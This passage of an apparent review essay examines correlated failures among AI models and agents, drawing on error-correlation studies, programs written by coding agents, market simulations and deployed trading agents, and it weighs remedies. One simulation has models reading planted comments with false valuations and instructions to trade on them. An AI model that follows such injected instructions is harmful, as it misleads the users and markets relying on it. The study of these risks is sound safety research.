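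The adjustment uses a standard model from educational testing. If θ is a model's ability, *b* a question's difficulty and *a* how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, then

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Zinner fitted these values to the results and checked whether two models' remaining errors still coincided. On average they didn't, so Zinner concludes that shared difficulty explains most of the overlap.

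The result is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. The two medians, 0.498 and −0.018, measure different quantities, so the second can't be read as a drop from the first. More importantly, the fit estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If 300 of the 395 models learned the same false claim, the fit rates a question about it as hard, and adjusting for difficulty removes the failure they share. In a standard fit, the remaining errors on each question roughly cancel out across the models, which keeps the average correlation between models' remaining errors close to zero whatever caused the failures.

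| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both models are wrong | whether a vote is likely to correct the error | how often both are wrong |
| Agreement adjusted for error rates | whether models fail together more often than chance | why they do |
| Correlation after adjusting for difficulty | whether some models share failures that others don't | a weakness that nearly all the models share |

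Zinner also put 1,500 new questions to ten models. Models from different families still failed together slightly more often than question difficulty explained, with an estimated effect of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093). In both datasets, groups of models with similar failures hardly matched the companies that made them, so the number of companies is a poor guide to the number of independent models.

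A severe test with conflicting instructions had a much larger effect, making joint failures 4.3 times as common. Zinner cautions that this doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in practice. But it suggests that models whose errors are otherwise fairly independent can fail together when they receive the same bad input, for example through a shared scaffold.

### Whether copies can choose differently

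Agents sometimes do better by making different choices, for example by looking for different faults. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this. They asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. Participants couldn't communicate, and some earned a reward for giving the same answer as another participant, some for giving a different one, and some for any valid answer.

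| Goal | Two copies of the same model agreed | Two people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer | 72% | 31% |
| Give different answers | 27% | 4% |

Two participants choosing evenly from 3.7 options would agree 27% of the time, while two choosing evenly from 25 options would agree 4% of the time. The models' effective range of choices was therefore several times narrower than people's, even when they were trying to differ.

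The models often understood the task and explained in their written reasoning that they should choose something obscure, but a copy that reasons the same way may choose the same obscure answer. They also knew enough valid answers, and they did better when Ballestero and colleagues instructed them to write a long list and pick from it at random. Raising the temperature, assigning different personas and pairing different models also reduced agreement, though even at extreme temperatures the models were worse than people at giving different answers. Telling a model that it was playing against its own copy made little difference.

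These were one-word answers, not agent designs. But they suggest that organisations running separate searches with the same proposing model may all get the same design when each asks for an unusual one.

### Forty-eight programs from one specification

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together much more often than independence would predict. Ron and colleagues modelled their test of coding agents on this experiment, and the agents' 48 programs also shared many failures.

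The study started with 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an initial test of 200 cases and went on to the main test of a million inputs. Of those 48, 27 never failed, and most of the other 21 shared a mistake in geometry.

Under the specification, each program must decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is large enough. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 8.

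The same mistake appeared across languages and harnesses. Of 52 pairs of failing programs from the same harness, 34 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different harnesses. The pairs from different harnesses also used different models, so changing both reduced the share of identical failures by only about 10 percentage points.

Ron and colleagues then let every possible group of three programs vote. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. They call this strong evidence that the approach is useful, but the single-program average exaggerates the benefit because one very bad program accounts for 10,469 of about 18,600 failures. No other program failed on at least 10,040 of those inputs, so the other two programs in a group can easily outvote it there. Without that program, the average for single programs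 would be about 173.

A vote fails when two of the three programs make the same mistake. If three programs each failed independently on 387 inputs in a million, two of them would fail together on less than one input in a million. The worst groups of three failed on 419 in a million. Choosing the right agent would have worked better than voting, because none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed. But the experiment covers only one specification, and nobody could have known beforehand which agent would do best.

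*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a second 2026 replication that also found many shared failures, and an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of those programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. Ghanem argues that AI systems that write, defend and test software may all miss the same flaws if they share training data, a model or a harness. Nobody has yet measured this across all three roles.

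### Two market simulations

Financial markets show what shared behaviour might do when agents also affect one another, but the two studies described here are mainly simulations.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) began by giving seven models 64 invented trading situations. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. The more capable two models were, the more similar their remaining tendencies, even across companies. Coming from the same company had no significant effect on similarity. The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of these results, because the seven models form only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them.

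They then simulated a market for one asset in which random traders were mixed with one kind of language model at a time. When the models had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the asset's true value. In another version, every model read comments in every round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders in this version were models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

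Shared behaviour can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the shared information is right. But the comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tests whether the models follow bad instructions. Each market had only one kind of model, so the experiment doesn't test whether mixing models would help.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated automated investment advisers that followed fixed rules rather than using language models. The advisers managed 5% of a market of 20 stocks. Each got its opinions on stocks from one of several model providers, and many also had rules to sell when prices became volatile or losses grew too large. The study mainly measured the size of the steepest five-day market falls that the advisers caused, taken at the worst 1%.

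| Change | Effect on these falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant provider | +0.2% (±5) |
| Much more personalised opinions | +6% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Varying the settings of the selling rules | −52% |
| Limiting the advisers' trading when it surges | −35% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Different opinions mostly move money between stocks. The large falls happen when many advisers follow similar rules and cut their holdings of risky assets at the same time. Adding providers did not change this, partly because a provider in Kohli's simulation affects only an adviser's opinions, and every provider's clients use the same kinds of selling rule. In a real product, changing the provider might also change when the agent sells.

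Providers mattered more when one of them began spreading false information. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the advisers, and by 0.19% when it served 10%. False information that reached every provider caused a fall of about 1.2%, regardless of how many providers there were.

The two studies aren't fully independent, because Kohli used Ross and colleagues' figure for how similar different providers' opinions are. Both also omit much of a real market, including competing investors who might profit by trading against the agents.

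### Real agents in one harness

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts in which agents traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens with users' real money for 21 days. Every agent ran the same Qwen model in the same harness, but users could write their own strategies and adjust five settings.

Within one hour on 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token. The average overlap between two accounts' portfolios, measured as the share of their combined tokens that both held, rose from 0.30 to 0.47.

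Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. That number is hard to interpret without a baseline. The agents took about 300,000 actions in total, or roughly 100 every ten minutes, so some cascades could be ordinary trading. The rush on 1 March is more striking, but it could have come from the shared model, the harness, the news or some combination of them.

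A second group gives clearer evidence about the harness, because a minor decision about the display steered hundreds of agents towards the same assets. The display listed the three assets whose prices had risen most, the three whose prices had fallen most and the three most traded. Agents chose the third-ranked riser 1.75 times as often as Barton and colleagues' model of the cut-off would predict without the display, although the fourth, which missed the list of risers, was in much the same market position. Nearly half of all new positions were in one of the nine displayed assets, compared with the 9% expected from random choice.

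The settings also concentrated losses. One combination of trading style and frequency accounted for about 11% of positions but 62% of forced closures. Most of these accounts used simulated money at live prices. Barton and colleagues show that a shared harness can make deployed agents act alike, but they don't trace the harness to an automated search.

### How far one design can spread

One product can now reach millions of people within weeks. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that, some weeks after launch, just over 3 million people prompted it at least once a week.

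At that scale, even a rare fault affects many people. If 3 million users each made one request a week and a fault affected one request in 100,000, about 30 people would encounter it each week. A developer testing a thousand requests would have only about a 1% chance of seeing it.

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen studied the same problem by interviewing 50 executives and specialists for *The AI Resilience Challenge*. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), their report distinguishes concentration risk, where many organisations depend on one supplier, from correlation risk, where different systems make similar bad decisions. Buying from several suppliers may not protect against either risk, because their products can run on the same model or cloud service. The report identifies possible dangers but doesn't estimate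 how often they occur or what they cost.

Real outages provide some evidence of shared dependence. *AIDA* (2026) compares activity on blockchain lending markets during AI outages with activity at matched times. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral, which bots often carry out, were less frequent during outages. This could be because many bots relied on the same AI services, but the sales also require prices to fall far enough, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

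### From design search to shared failures

Automated search can create a monoculture of agents only if several things happen in sequence, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

| Step | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Searches start from the same designs | ADAS and AgentBreeder use the same seven hand-made agents | what companies use in their own searches |
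| Searches use the same benchmarks | general knowledge, reading and science tests recur in published searches | failures traced to a gap in those tests |
| Proposing models suggest similar things | models repeat themselves and one another on open-ended requests | a comparison of separate organisations' searches |
| Searches return similar designs | half of the AFlow workflows in one study used voting | proof that wider searches would return safer or less correlated ones |
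| Many organisations deploy the winners | a Darwin Gödel Machine scaffold improved other models too | a count of deployed agents that came from searches |
| The shared design causes shared failures | Barton and colleagues' display steered many agents to the same assets | the same test on a design that a search produced |

The fifth step is the weakest. Muse shows how quickly one product can spread, but we can't tell from its popularity whether a search designed it. Google Cloud is spreading a search tool by selling AlphaEvolve, but its customers may use it to find quite different things.

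Shah and Kathrotia report that common failures depend more on the harness than on the model family. This is evidence that if the same design did spread, different models using it would make similar mistakes, at least ones like quitting before testing. The model may matter more for errors of knowledge or reasoning, such as the geometry mistake.

These studies weren't designed to find real incidents caused by automated design searches, so the absence of any in their results doesn't show that none has happened. To establish the link, investigators would have to find agents at several organisations that failed for the same reason, trace the faulty part to a search, and show that the agents would have succeeded without that part. The ancestry records that systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine keep would help investigators trace the part to a search, if companies kept those records after deployment.

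### Which remedies the measurements support

Using more providers helps when one provider fails or spreads false information, but it helps less with mistakes that many models share. A buyer can learn more about shared mistakes by comparing the models' errors than by counting providers. In Zinner's experiments, replacing one model service with another reduced shared failures more than giving the models different sources of evidence did, contrary to Zinner's prediction. But the replacements changed several things at once, so the change of company may not have been the cause.

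Voting works best against faults that only one program has. A different kind of check is more promising for shared mistakes. For example, a simple test with the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) would expose the geometry error however many programs gave the same wrong answer. Ghanem recommends rule-based code analysis tools and mathematical proofs because they don't depend on a model's judgement. These methods catch only some kinds of fault, and even a proof can't help if the specification is wrong.

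Ghanem also proposes a test of whether a checker is independent of the model that wrote the code. The test divides the share of the model's flaws that the checker misses by the share it misses among independently planted flaws. If the checker misses 30% of the model's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and its usual accuracy overstates how well it catches that model's flaws. The planted flaws need to be about as hard to find as the real ones, or the ratio will partly measure difficulty.

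The evidence for varying the scaffold is most direct where the scaffold decides when agents act or what they see. In Kohli's simulation, different settings for the selling rules halved the steepest falls. In Barton and colleagues' second group, replacing the model would probably have left much of the shared preference, because every agent would still have seen the same nine assets. Showing each agent a different list of assets might have spread their choices, but nobody has tested this or whether it would have lost them money.
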